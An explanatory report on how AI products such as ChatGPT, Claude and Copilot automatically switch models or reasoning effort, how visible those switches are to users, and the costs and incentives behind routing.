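# Hidden automatic model switching: effects on predictability, trust and oversight

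## What automatic model switching is, and when it is hidden

Automatic model switching means that software chooses which AI model answers a request, or how much computation that model spends on it. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot all do it in some form. Switching saves money, keeps a busy service running and spares people a long menu of models. Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the old ChatGPT menu a "very confusing mess" before GPT-5 launched, and that many users then took GPT-5 for a single model. Some products show users that a switch has happened, while others show nothing or show it only to users who know where to look.

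Under the rules described in OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the model can change several times in a chat without the user selecting a new one. In an invented session from mid-2026, a subscriber to the Plus plan leaves the selector on Instant and asks for a translation of an email. GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model, answers. The subscriber then pastes in two clauses of a lease and asks whether they conflict. The software rates this as harder and passes it to GPT-5.5 Thinking, which works through the problem before replying. Because the reasoning is brief, the screen may show no trace of it. The next question is easy and goes back to Instant. After the 160th message in three hours, a smaller "mini" version takes over. The model has now changed three times, although the subscriber has touched no control and the product has been called ChatGPT throughout.

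On paid plans, ChatGPT users now set the thinking level themselves, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. But when a user runs out of Thinking messages, ChatGPT may continue "with another available model". The Business plan also has a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking while the selector stays on Instant.

### The moving parts

A *model* is a trained neural network that turns a prompt into an answer. Companies run several models that differ in strength, speed and price. *Reasoning effort* is how much computation a model uses on a request before and while it answers, mostly to write out intermediate steps that the user may not see. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a review of problems in the company's programming tool, says that "in general, the longer the model thinks, the better the output." More effort also makes answers slower and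 more expensive.

Model and effort level can substitute for each other. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, in October 2026 some subscribers had GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium effort in a default preset where others had GPT-6.1 Sol at Light. A record of what happened is therefore incomplete unless it includes both the model and the effort level.

A *router* is software that decides, before any answer exists, which model will handle each request or how much effort the model will spend. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that weighs the complexity of the conversation, among other signals. A *cascade* tries a cheap model first, checks its answer, and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer looks inadequate. Hard questions take longer in a cascade because two models work on them.

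A *fallback* is a switch to another model because the chosen one is unavailable or over quota, or because a safety check bars it from answering. A fallback can be a large downgrade. When a subscriber on ChatGPT's $200 plan uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, which is from an older generation and runs at lower effort. The plan also includes a stronger option, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, but subscribers have to find it in the menu themselves.

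A *moving alias* is a model name whose underlying version changes over time. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT in October 2026, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" onto it. People who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept that model. "Latest" now leads to GPT-6.2 for accounts with the newer menu.

### What sets off a switch

The trigger matters because it determines whether a user could see the switch coming, even in principle.

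In the lease example, the trigger is *difficulty*. Copilot's Auto setting in the code editor VS Code now rates each task on factors such as how much reasoning it needs and how hard a bug will be to diagnose, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026). Because a difficulty switch depends on what the user typed, an attentive user might learn to anticipate it, but only by finding out afterwards which model handled each request.

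*Cost or load* covers switches that save money or waiting time, or that avoid a crowded server. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, Copilot's Auto in editors such as Xcode and Eclipse selects a model based on system health and model performance, without assessing the task. These switches depend on other people's traffic, so users can't predict them from their own requests. A company administrator may also make the choice. OpenAI gives administrators of company accounts a setting called "Redirect Auto Router to Thinking mini", which sends every reasoning request in Auto to the smaller model unless an employee manually picks the larger one.

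An *exhausted quota* is easier to foresee, provided that the user can see the counter.

A *safety classifier* is an automated check that flags a request or answer as risky and can block or reroute it. Anthropic describes its own as smaller AI systems that check for requests in guarded areas such as biology. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including web search results, files and stored memory, so a switch can surprise even a careful user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

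A *version update* happens on the company's schedule. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, and conversations begun with it continued under GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. A user who reopened one of these conversations would see GPT-5.1's earlier answers above replies from a different model.

### How much the user can see

Whatever triggers them, switches differ in how visible they are to the user. A switch is *announced* if the user gets a notice when it happens or before. It is *labelled* if the answer carries the name of the model, even if the name appears only when the cursor rests on it. The other three kinds are progressively less visible: switches that the product discloses only if the user asks, switches that appear only in logs or in the data that programs exchange, and switches that the user has no way of finding out about at the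 time. These three are all *hidden switches*, meaning changes of model or effort that nobody tells the user about when they happen.

The table groups documented cases by what triggers the switch and how visible it is. An empty cell means there is no documented example, but products may still behave that way.

| Trigger | Announced | Labelled on the answer | Only if the user asks | Only in logs or response data | Not disclosed at the time |
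|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | ChatGPT with GPT-5.5: visible trace for longer reasoning | Copilot Auto in VS Code: model name on hover | | Amazon Bedrock prompt routing: model name in the response data | |
| Cost or load | Claude Code, March 2026: dialog about a lower default effort | Copilot in the terminal: model name beside each response | | OpenRouter: name of the substitute model in the response data | ChatGPT, January 2026: accidental cut to Extended thinking |
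| Exhausted quota | Codex, 2025: offer of a smaller model at 90% of the limit | | | | |
| Safety classifier | Claude Fable 5: notice when an Opus model takes over | | ChatGPT, October 2025: rerouting of conversations showing distress | Codex, February 2026: GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Fable 5 at launch: reduced help with building frontier models |
| Version update | Google Gemini: notice before the "latest" name moves | | | | |

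The Bedrock, OpenRouter and Gemini entries come from *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026), which surveys what eight AI platforms and serving systems document about their own routing. Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests to many providers, both report which model answered, but only to the developer's program. The developer decides whether to tell the person using the app. The same switch can therefore be visible in one app and hidden in another. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude's own apps show a notice when a classifier moves a conversation to another model, and they label the answer. A company that builds on Anthropic's programming interface has to set up the fallback itself. It then receives a note in the response data, which it may or may not pass on to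 its users.

In the January case, OpenAI changed the model's effort without changing the model. On January 10, 2026, it deliberately shortened the thinking time of two ChatGPT settings because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened a third setting, Extended, by mistake. It restored Extended on February 4 and explained the whole sequence in a release note that day. For more than three weeks, people who had asked for long reasoning got less of it under the same label. OpenAI could hardly have announced a change it did not know it had made, which is one reason to doubt that notices alone can solve the problem.

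The safety row holds the most disputed cases. In an *Ask HN* thread (2026) on Hacker News, a Codex subscriber reported noticing in February 2026 that the tool had become slower and felt different. After switching on detailed logging, the subscriber found GPT-5.2 named in the record of a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, and suspected that a cybersecurity check was responsible. The Fable 5 entry is a case of hidden reduction in help that may not have involved a second model. At launch, Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness on certain AI-development requests without notifying the user, as Willison recounted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. Fable 5 was therefore at both ends of the safety row in the same month, because the trigger left Anthropic free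 to decide whether users would be told.

Some switches are hard to place in the table. When ChatGPT ran GPT-5.5 Thinking briefly and showed no trace, it is unclear whether the switch was undisclosed or the user could have learned of it by asking. OpenAI had promised in October 2025 that ChatGPT would name the active model on request, but that was in a note about GPT-5, several releases earlier. The drop to the mini version after 160 messages is just as hard to classify. OpenAI published the rule in advance, and a user who had read it and kept count would know about the switch, but few people count their messages.

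### Terms for the user's side

A *mental model* is a user's working idea of what a system can do, when it fails and how it will respond. The term does not refer to an AI model. For example, the subscriber with the lease might believe that ChatGPT is good at contracts and poor at long sums, and choose what to ask accordingly.

*Trust calibration* is the match between how much a user relies on a system and how reliable it is. A user can waste time by rechecking every answer from a system that is nearly always right, or pass along mistakes by rechecking nothing from a weak one. *Complacency* is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right.

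A *mode error* is an action that suits the state the user thinks the system is in, but not its actual state. Suppose the subscriber pastes in the whole lease and signs it based on the reply, believing the reply came from Thinking when it came from the mini version. Doing so would have been reasonable an hour earlier, when Thinking was still answering.

*Adaptive automation* changes its own mode or level of help, as Copilot's Auto does. In *adaptable automation*, the user makes that change, as with ChatGPT's thinking slider. Many products combine the two by switching automatically but letting the user turn this off.

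In a *mixed-initiative system*, either the user or the system can start an action. Codex worked this way when it offered a smaller model to users who had reached 90% of their quota and let them decide whether to switch.

Two more terms describe remedies. An *override* is a control that lets the user choose, refuse or reverse a switch. A *route receipt*, a term Schmalbach coined, is a short record attached to an individual answer. It lists the model, effort, tools and fallbacks that produced the answer.

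### Switching and ordinary variation

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model at the same effort can answer the same question well one day and badly the next. Switching is different because it changes the odds of a good answer, which random variation leaves fixed.

A user can rarely tell from a single answer which model produced it. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong model gets 90% of some kind of question right, a weak one gets 70%, and the weak one handles a tenth of the requests. The weak model is three times as likely to give a wrong answer, but the chance that it produced any given wrong answer is only one in four, because the strong model handles nine times as many requests. Over twenty similar questions, the strong model would average 18 right and the weak one 14, but chance could move either score by a point or two, so a score of 16 wouldn't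 settle which model was answering. Even this comparison requires the user to ask twenty comparable questions, recognise every wrong answer, and get the same model every time.

Even companies with far better data than users have trouble detecting changes. Between early March and mid-April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that lowered its quality. One cut the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which a dialog in the product explained. The other two were a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to write more briefly, neither of which switched the model or effort level. Each change affected different users on a different schedule. Complaints began in early March. Anthropic acknowledged that it at first found them hard to distinguish from "normal variation in user feedback" and that its own tests did not reproduce the problems. If Anthropic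 could not distinguish a real change from noise for weeks, a user with one chat window has little hope of doing so by feel.

Designers are also removing some of the cues that help users sense a switch. In an update to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made the tone of quick and slow answers more similar, so that higher effort would not feel "like you’re switching to a different mode". This makes conversation smoother, but users can tell less from an answer's style about how much work went into it.

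A user may lose nothing from a silent switch when asking about a dinner recipe, but a good deal when asking about a lease. Disclosing the switch seems to have little drawback if it only means showing the model's name when the cursor hovers, as Copilot already does. The drawbacks seem larger if each notice interrupts someone's work or helps an attacker locate a safety check, and neither is justified if the notice doesn't change what the user does.

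## How a router chooses a model and how much it saves

A router has to choose a model before any model has answered, so it estimates how likely each one is to handle the request well and how much each would cost, then weighs quality against cost.

### From request to decision

Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, a post from November 2026, describes a router that developers can place in front of more than 40 models. The router first checks what the request needs, such as image input or a certain output format, and drops the models that can't supply it. It then reads the developer's standing instructions, the list of available tools and the conversation so far to estimate how well each remaining model would answer. Finally, it picks one according to the mode the developer has chosen, which favours quality, low cost or a balance of the two.

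A request's *features* are the properties used to make such an estimate. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) introduced a router for companies that send their AI traffic through Cloudflare's network. The router's classifier scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). A request to fix a typo in a heading would presumably score low on all four.

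A router also has to predict cost, because providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and nobody knows beforehand how many tokens a model will use for reasoning. Models with similar accuracy and cost can also differ in speed. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated response times of 262 and 32 seconds for two such models. They knew of no router that weighed speed together with accuracy and cost.

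The last step is a comparison. The router uses the strong model when its predicted gain in success exceeds a price factor times its extra cost:

p(strong) − p(weak) > λ × (c(strong) − c(weak))

Here p is the predicted chance of a good answer and c is the predicted cost. The price factor λ is the increase in p that the operator requires for each extra unit of cost.

Suppose the weak model costs 1 unit per call, the strong one costs 10, and λ is 0.02. The router then chooses the strong model only if it raises the predicted chance of success by more than 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. For the email translation from the earlier example, the router might predict 95% for the strong model and 90% for the weak one, so it chooses the weak one. For the two lease clauses, it might predict 85% and 50%, so it chooses the strong one. If the operator raises λ to 0.05, the threshold rises to 45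 points and the router sends the lease to the weak model too, although neither the lease nor the models have changed. A λ of 0.02 values a good answer at 50 units, the cost of five calls to the strong model, but the user might value it very differently.

### What the mistakes cost

At the same prices, consider­ing 100 requests, this example assumes for simplicity that the strong model answers all of them correctly and the weak model only 60. Perfect routing costs 60 × 1 + 40 × 10 = 460, or 4.6 per request. A cascade tries the weak model on every request and accepts 60 of its answers, so it costs 100 × 1 + 40 × 10 = 500, or 5 per request. The extra 40 is the cost of the weak answers it discards. The cascade is still cheaper than sending every request to the strong model, as long as it can accept more than one weak answer in ten.

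| Scheme | Average cost | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model for everything | 1 | 60 |
| Strong model for everything | 10 | 100 |
| Random choice, 60% to the weak model | 4.6 | 76 |
| Router with no mistakes | 4.6 | 100 |
| Router that misjudges one request in ten | 4.78 | 96 |
| Cascade with no mistakes | 5 | 100 |
| Cascade that misjudges one answer in ten | 5.2 | 96 |

These figures leave out the cost of running the router itself, or of checking the cascade's answers.

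A router that sends an easy request to the strong model wastes 9 units without improving the answer. If it sends a hard request to the weak model, it saves 9 units but the user gets a wrong answer. A cascade can fail in the same two ways. It wastes 10 units when it rejects a good answer from the weak model, and when it accepts a bad one, it saves 10 units but passes the error on to the user.

Sending a hard request to the cheaper model hurts the user but lowers the bill, so an operator who watches only spending would take it for an improvement. If the router made four such mistakes and also sent four easy requests to the more expensive model, it would cost exactly 4.6 per request, the same as a perfect router. The four lost answers all come from the 40 hard requests, so someone who asks mostly hard questions would see about one failure in ten, rather than the overall rate of one in twenty-five.

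The random row is included because any mixture of a cheap and an expensive model saves money. Randomly sending 60% of questions to the cheap model and 40% to the expensive one cuts the bill by 54%, the same as the perfect router, but gets only 76 answers right. Readers can therefore learn little about a router from its savings unless they also know the quality that random assignment would have reached at the same price.

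### Rules, classifiers, language models and cascades

The simplest routers follow hand-written rules, such as sending long prompts or prompts containing code to the strong model. Rules run instantly and developers can read them, but a rule based on length can misjudge a short, hard question. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many AI providers, compared two of its own routers in its *Auto Routing Benchmark*, using three Gemini models at different prices. One router used rules to score complexity, and the other, a *semantic* router, chose models by the meaning of the request. A shuffled control spent the same amount but assigned the models at random. With savings of about 58%, the semantic router got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and the rule-based one got 71. Only the semantic router did significantly better than the control.

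A trained classifier learns which past requests each model handled well. It can be too fast for anyone to notice. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes Clef, a pair of models that return probabilities for a fixed set of choices instead of writing text. The median response time was 39 milliseconds for the smaller model and 209 milliseconds for the larger. The weakness of a trained classifier is that it is trained for a particular set of models, and that set keeps changing.

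A language model can also act as the router. It can understand unusual requests better, but each decision adds the cost and delay of another model call. In a second test by LiteLLM, a language model sorted tasks into four tiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 handled the simple tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 the medium ones, and Claude Opus 5 the top two tiers. LiteLLM included the sorting calls in the total cost.

A cascade checks an actual answer instead of relying on a prediction. This works well when checking is easy, as with program code that can be run against tests. The lease is harder because a checker would need to be about as capable as the strong model at interpreting it to detect whether two clauses conflict.

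### Savings in tests

Much of the early case for routing came from FrugalGPT, a cascade, and RouteLLM, a router trained on people's preferences between answers. According to Schmalbach, FrugalGPT matched a strong model at far lower cost in some settings, and RouteLLM cut costs while preserving quality. Both results are now historical because the models and prices they were based on are long out of date.

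In January 2026, Li and colleagues set routers a harder test. They collected the answers of 33 models to almost 24,000 prompts so that they could calculate what any router's choices would have cost. To measure savings, they used 13 leading models of the time on ten sets of problems, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Their baseline was GPT-5, the model with the highest average accuracy, because a company could send every prompt to it instead of using a router.

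The best routers beat GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it while spending up to 31.7% less. Several others never reached GPT-5's accuracy at any setting. FrugalGPT and another two-model scheme struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, although it drew on its own pool of models, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. Li and colleagues picked the baseline model in hindsight, which makes it a little harder to beat. But they also credited each router with the savings at its cheapest adequate setting, which favors the routers because an operator would have to find that setting in advance.

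In their separate test with 20 small models, the leading routers all performed about equally well, and close to a simple policy of using one fixed model for each set of problems. Much of the routers' benefit may therefore come from telling mathematics apart from programming, rather than from identifying which mathematics problems are hard. The choice of model matters most on questions that few models can answer. On the 410 questions that no more than three of the 20 models could answer, two of the best routers were right less than a quarter of the time.

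In a more recent test by Cloudflare itself, its Auto Router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but had a success rate ten percentage points lower, InfoQ reported in October 2026. The router saves two-thirds of the price of an Opus run but loses an average of 0.1 successes per run, so it is worth using only if a success is worth less than about 6.7 times the price of an Opus run. If a run costs 30 cents, the break-even value is $2. Correctly sorting a support ticket might be worth less than that, but an hour of a programmer's time is worth more. The calculation changes if someone can spot failures cheaply and rerun them on Opus.

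LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports that one deployment with more than 450 users saved 51.1%, or $12,249, over four months and 272,876 requests, which is about four and a half cents per request. In a different evaluation on live traffic, the router's answers matched or beat those of the model already in use on 88.1% of 143 judged turns and were worse on the rest, about one in eight. LiteLLM sells the router. The savings and quality figures also come from different evaluations, so they don't show how the router affected answer quality in the deployment that saved $12,249.

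### What GPT-5's router went by

In August 2025, OpenAI added a router to all of ChatGPT. OpenAI said the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit intent, such as a prompt that includes "think hard about this". Users who knew about the last signal had a little control over the choice through ordinary wording.

OpenAI also said it trained the router on when users switched models themselves, how often people preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. The first two signals depend on what users notice. A user who catches a bad answer may switch to the stronger model, which gives the router data to learn from, but a user who believes a wrong answer provides no such data. Only measured correctness can make up for that, and it is easier to measure for arithmetic than for advice about a lease. OpenAI trained the router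 continuously, so the same prompt could go to a different model a month later even without a new release.

OpenAI called the router a temporary arrangement and said it planned to integrate the capabilities into a single model.

### Effort as the same decision on a finer scale

A router can also choose how long a single model thinks, applying the same rule one effort level at a time. Suppose low, medium and high effort cost 1, 3 and 10, and have success rates of 70%, 85% and 90%. With λ at 0.02, moving from low to medium must raise the success rate by more than 4 points. It raises it by 15, so the router moves to medium. Moving from medium to high must add more than 14 points but adds only 5, so the router stays at medium.

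Anthropic's advice to developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a similar pattern across five effort levels. Most of the gain in capability comes at or below the third level, "high", which is the default for developers. Moving up to high raised scores on most of the coding and knowledge-work tests that Anthropic tracks. Going one level further raised scores slightly on its internal coding tests and used many more tokens. At lower effort, the model is more likely to stop before finishing a long task.

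According to the same guide, effort barely changes the length of the model's replies. Users therefore usually can't recognise a low-effort answer by how short it is. Effort levels also aren't comparable between models, and Anthropic tells developers to rerun their tests when they move to a new model.

A model can also adjust its own thinking time. Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.1 Instant could "decide when to think before responding", that GPT-5.1 Thinking adjusted its thinking time to each question, and that the Auto setting continued to route between models. One answer could therefore depend on both Auto's choice of model and that model's automatic control of its thinking time.

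### How current products choose

OpenAI has gradually returned the choice to users. Within days of GPT-5's launch, it added manual Fast and Thinking modes beside Auto, although Altman said that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. By GPT-5.4, The Decoder reported that Auto was an option in a "Configure" menu, and TechRadar found it on by default. Since GPT-6 arrived, paying users have set the level with a slider. GPT-6 Sol covers every level from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro level uses a different model. Free and Go users get a "Think" option for harder questions, which, according to OpenAI, makes the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, think more. Automatic choice remains in the Business setting that adds thinking to Instant, and in the fallbacks that apply after a user reaches a limit.

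GitHub, by contrast, has expanded automatic model selection. *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) announced in June that the feature was available on the website and mobile app for every plan. Copilot chooses a model based on the complexity of the request and which models are available at that moment. Depending on the plan and the employer's policies, it may pick Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini. A switch can therefore change which company's model answers, as well as how capable that model is.

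Developers who build on Claude choose the model and set an effort level, and the model varies how much it thinks within that level. At high effort and above, it thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. The Gemini documentation that Schmalbach surveyed in April 2026 covers Vertex AI, Google's developer platform, where developers can name a model or let the platform choose one based on the content of the request. They can also set a "thinking budget" that trades quality against speed.

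### People who never change the default

The best argument for automatic routing is that most people never change a default setting. In the worked example, someone who stays on the weak default model gets 60 right answers out of 100, and the imperfect router raises that to 96. Someone who always picked the strong model drops from 100 to 96. If the first group is much larger than the second, the router does far more good than harm, even though most complaints will come from the second group.

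TidBITS (2025), a technology newsletter, made this argument when GPT-5 launched. ChatGPT had long defaulted to GPT-4o, which was fast but weaker than the reasoning models in the same menu. TidBITS expected that people who had never tried another model would get much better responses, while those who chose carefully might be frustrated when the router picked a different model. It believed this about many users but had no measurements, though use of reasoning did rise after the launch. The argument also depends on the default otherwise being weak. A company could make the strong model the default for everyone, but in the example, that would cost 10 per request instead of 4.78.

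### Costs that the price per request leaves out

Some companies have tried routing and given it up. Manifest, which makes software for managing calls to AI models, launched a router in March 2026 and deprecated it in June. The router sorted requests into four tiers of complexity, and about 7,000 users had access to it. *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours* (Perez, 2026) reports mixed results and many complaints.

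A prompt often doesn't show how hard the task is. A request to evaluate and improve the tests in a software project is simple for a personal web page and very hard for the Linux kernel, but the prompt can be identical, and the difficulty appears only once the model opens the files. Microsoft's router partly addresses this by choosing again at every step of a task, using the conversation so far. But later steps can mislead a router too. InfoQ noted that practitioners had questioned how well Cloudflare's score for stakes would work in a long session of automated work. For example, "yes, go ahead" looks trivial on its own, even when it approves the deletion of a database.

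Perez's second reason is caching. In a long conversation, the model must process the whole history again at every turn. Providers cache the processed history and charge 75% to 90% less for reusing it, by Perez's figures. The cache belongs to one model, so after a switch the new model must process the history at full price. In the worked example, the strong model charges ten times as much as the weak one. With a 90% discount, rereading the history on the strong model costs 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as reading it for the first time on the weak model, so the switch saves money only on the new text. If the strong model charged only three times as much, switching to the weak model would more than triple the cost of reading the history.

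A router can avoid losing the cache by staying with the current model. Microsoft's router does this when that model's cache is probably still available and its expected quality is comparable. Perez finds it ironic that a router would do its job by not switching models. Changing the effort level can also lose the cache. On Claude, changing the overall effort setting restarts it, but Anthropic is testing a way to change effort for individual messages that keeps it. LiteLLM disputes that caching makes routing pointless and reports that its router was 37% to 69% cheaper than caching alone across five datasets. Perez gives no savings figures for comparison. Both may be right about their own customers, because switching models loses little cached text when requests are short and unrelated, but a lot during a day-long programming session.

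Repeated prompts also reduce the savings. The imperfect router in the example loses four answers in 100. If the users notice, ask again and reach the strong model, the average cost rises from 4.78 to 5.18, almost the same as the imperfect cascade. The router is then in effect a cascade in which the user does the checking. If the second attempt also goes to the weak model, the user pays again without making progress. LiteLLM has added a feature that moves a request up one tier when it is stuck in a loop of retries.

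Perez also objects that unpredictability itself costs money. A team that builds on a language model writes and tests its instructions on that model. When a router can substitute another model, the team has more combinations to test and more possible causes for every fault. Manifest's engineers now choose the model and effort themselves for each task. That suits people who know the models well, but it doesn't help those who have never opened the model menu.

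## When the cheapest route is not the user's best route

A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for every attempt its models make at a task, while the subscriber loses only time on extra attempts. Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, analyzes what happens when such a company sets the routing and the user responds by trying again or giving up. The results are proofs about a simplified game between one provider and one user, not measurements of real customers.

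### The game

The provider has two models, a standard one and a reasoning one that succeeds more often but is slower and costs more to run. The provider first chooses which model gets the task and the probability of passing it to the reasoning model if the standard one fails. The user sees this policy and then decides whether to keep prompting after a failure.

Five quantities determine what each side does:

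- p is the chance that one attempt succeeds.
- t is the delay the user bears for each attempt.
- c is the provider's cost for each attempt.
- V is the value of the finished task to the user.
- P is the provider's penalty if the user abandons the task, mostly the future revenue it expects to lose from cancelled subscriptions.

Mahmood measures all costs in the same monetary unit. The *net value per pass* is Vp − t, the expected benefit of one attempt minus the cost of waiting. If it is positive, another attempt is worth the user's time.

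When both models have positive net value, the user keeps trying whichever model answers and never leaves, so the provider never incurs the penalty. An attempt that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so a finished task costs the provider c/p, and its cheapest policy is to use the model with the lower c/p. The user gets V − t/p and therefore wants the model with the lower t/p. Mahmood defines the *misalignment gap* as the difference between what the user would get under the best available policy for them and what they get under the provider's cheapest policy.

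For example, take a task worth V = 1:

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt, p | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Delay per attempt, t | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Provider's cost per attempt, c | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Net value per pass, Vp − t | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average attempts until success, 1/p | 5 | 1.25 |
| Provider's cost per success, c/p | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| User's delay per success, t/p | 0.5 | 0.25 |
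| User's final result, V − t/p | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The provider picks the standard model because it halves the cost per success. The user gets 0.5 instead of 0.75. With these numbers, the user loses exactly what the provider saves, 0.25, so there is no overall saving. The conflict would disappear if the reasoning model cost less than 0.2 per attempt, because the provider would then prefer it too.

As a compromise, the provider could try the standard model once and escalate after the first failure, which would cost it 0.45 and give the user 0.7. It has no reason to do so while the user is willing to keep retrying the standard model, which costs the provider 0.25. Mahmood found that in most cases the provider does best by using a single model, and that cascades benefit it only under narrow conditions.

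One of those conditions holds when the same task is worth only 0.4 to the user. The standard model's net value falls to −0.02, while the reasoning model's is 0.12. The user will give up after a failure unless the chance of escalation is at least 12%. If losing the user would cost the provider more than 0.35, its cheapest policy is to escalate exactly 12% of failures. The user then keeps trying but ends up with −0.02, no better than if they had quit after the first failure. Going straight to the reasoning model would have given them 0.15.

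### Slowing the models down

Mahmood's most worrying result is that a provider can profit from throttling, or deliberately slowing a model, when the abandonment penalty P is no higher than the cheaper model's cost per success. Users who tire of waiting send fewer prompts, so a provider that can't raise its subscription price can use delay as a hidden price increase.

In the example with V = 1, that threshold is 0.25. Suppose P is only 0.1 and the provider raises the standard model's delay from 0.1 to 0.21. A second attempt is then no longer worth the wait, so the user leaves if the first one fails. The provider pays 0.05 for the attempt and an average of 0.08 in penalties, a total of 0.13 instead of 0.25. The user's result drops from 0.5 to slightly below zero, and four tasks in five remain unfinished. If P were 0.5, the longer delay would raise the provider's total cost to 0.45, so it would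 do better to keep the original delay.

Mahmood suggests three ways to prevent this. Users can cancel more readily, providers can offer guarantees, or users can opt out of routing and choose the model themselves. The first two make a failed task more expensive for the provider. Opting out also closes the gap in the original example, since the user would pick the reasoning model and get 0.75. But the provider's cost would double to 0.5, which gives the provider a reason to limit that choice through quotas or higher-priced plans.

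An opt-out also helps only the people who use it. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium in March 2026, it added startup notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change, but found that most users stayed on medium.

### When the user can't see the policy

In Mahmood's game, the user knows the routing policy and both models' success rates. Mahmood acknowledges that real routing policies are hidden, and that a product might name the model that answered without revealing the chance of escalation. The user then has to estimate that chance from past answers.

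The provider can save money by escalating less often than users expect. In the example with V = 0.4, a user who believes that at least 12% of failures lead to escalation will keep trying. Escalating at that rate costs the provider 0.33 per finished task. Never escalating costs it only 0.25, but leaves the user 0.08 worse off than quitting after the first failure. Even if every answer named the model that produced it, the user would need to see about 24 failures without an escalation before the chance of such a run at a true rate of 12% fell below 5%.

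Without the names, failures are the user's main clue to which model is answering. Suppose the user starts out thinking both models are equally likely. At the success rates in the table, one failure raises the probability that the standard model is answering to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. But a task that is too hard for both models would produce the same failures. The user may therefore blame the task and abandon something the reasoning model could have solved, or blame the routing and keep pressing for a stronger model that would also fail.

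The game also depends on users recognising failure. Someone asking whether two lease clauses conflict may accept a wrong answer and stop there. If users accept every wrong answer in the V = 1 example, each session lasts one attempt. The user gets 0.1 from the standard model or 0.6 from the reasoning model, before counting the harm of acting on a mistake. The gap doubles to 0.5, and the provider incurs no penalty because nobody has knowingly given up.

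Mahmood also assumes that retries are independent and have the same chance of success, but a model that lacks the skill for a task may fail every time. Its cost per success would then be much higher than c/p, so escalating would look better to the provider as well as to the user.

Economists call it *moral hazard* when one side can cut its costs through a choice that the other side can't observe. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to AI providers, which can covertly use cheaper models. It proposes paying providers according to the measured quality of their answers. But quality measurements are noisy, so a provider may pay for the expensive model and still receive a low score, which weakens its reason to use that model.

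### Do companies route to save money?

AI companies have a strong financial motive to send users to cheaper models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion of it on the computing needed to answer users, including those who paid nothing. The evidence is mixed on whether companies have acted on this motive.

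Microsoft offers a fairly clear example of a company substituting cheaper models. According to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *GPT-5.6开放，跑分之外的隐忧* (2026), Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Microsoft was using its own MAI models in place of OpenAI's for some work in Excel and Outlook. The MAI models were handling tens of thousands of requests a week. Microsoft describes them as ten times as cost-efficient as GPT-5.5, though the outlet says the company also wanted to depend less on one supplier. If the MAI models do those jobs equally well, users lose nothing from the switch.

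OpenAI and Anthropic have both reduced reasoning effort, but they gave other reasons. OpenAI cut ChatGPT's thinking time in January 2026 to make responses faster, then made another small reduction to the Standard setting on February 3 after testing. Anthropic said that at high effort Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that medium effort also made users' allowances last longer. Such cuts save computing power whatever the reason, but they also shorten the wait, so neither is an example of the throttling in Mahmood's game.

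GPT-5's router is evidence against the simple suspicion that automatic switching just moves users to cheaper models, because it increased the use of expensive ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites Altman's figures from shortly after launch. The share of users using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. A source told WIRED that the slower answers reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day.

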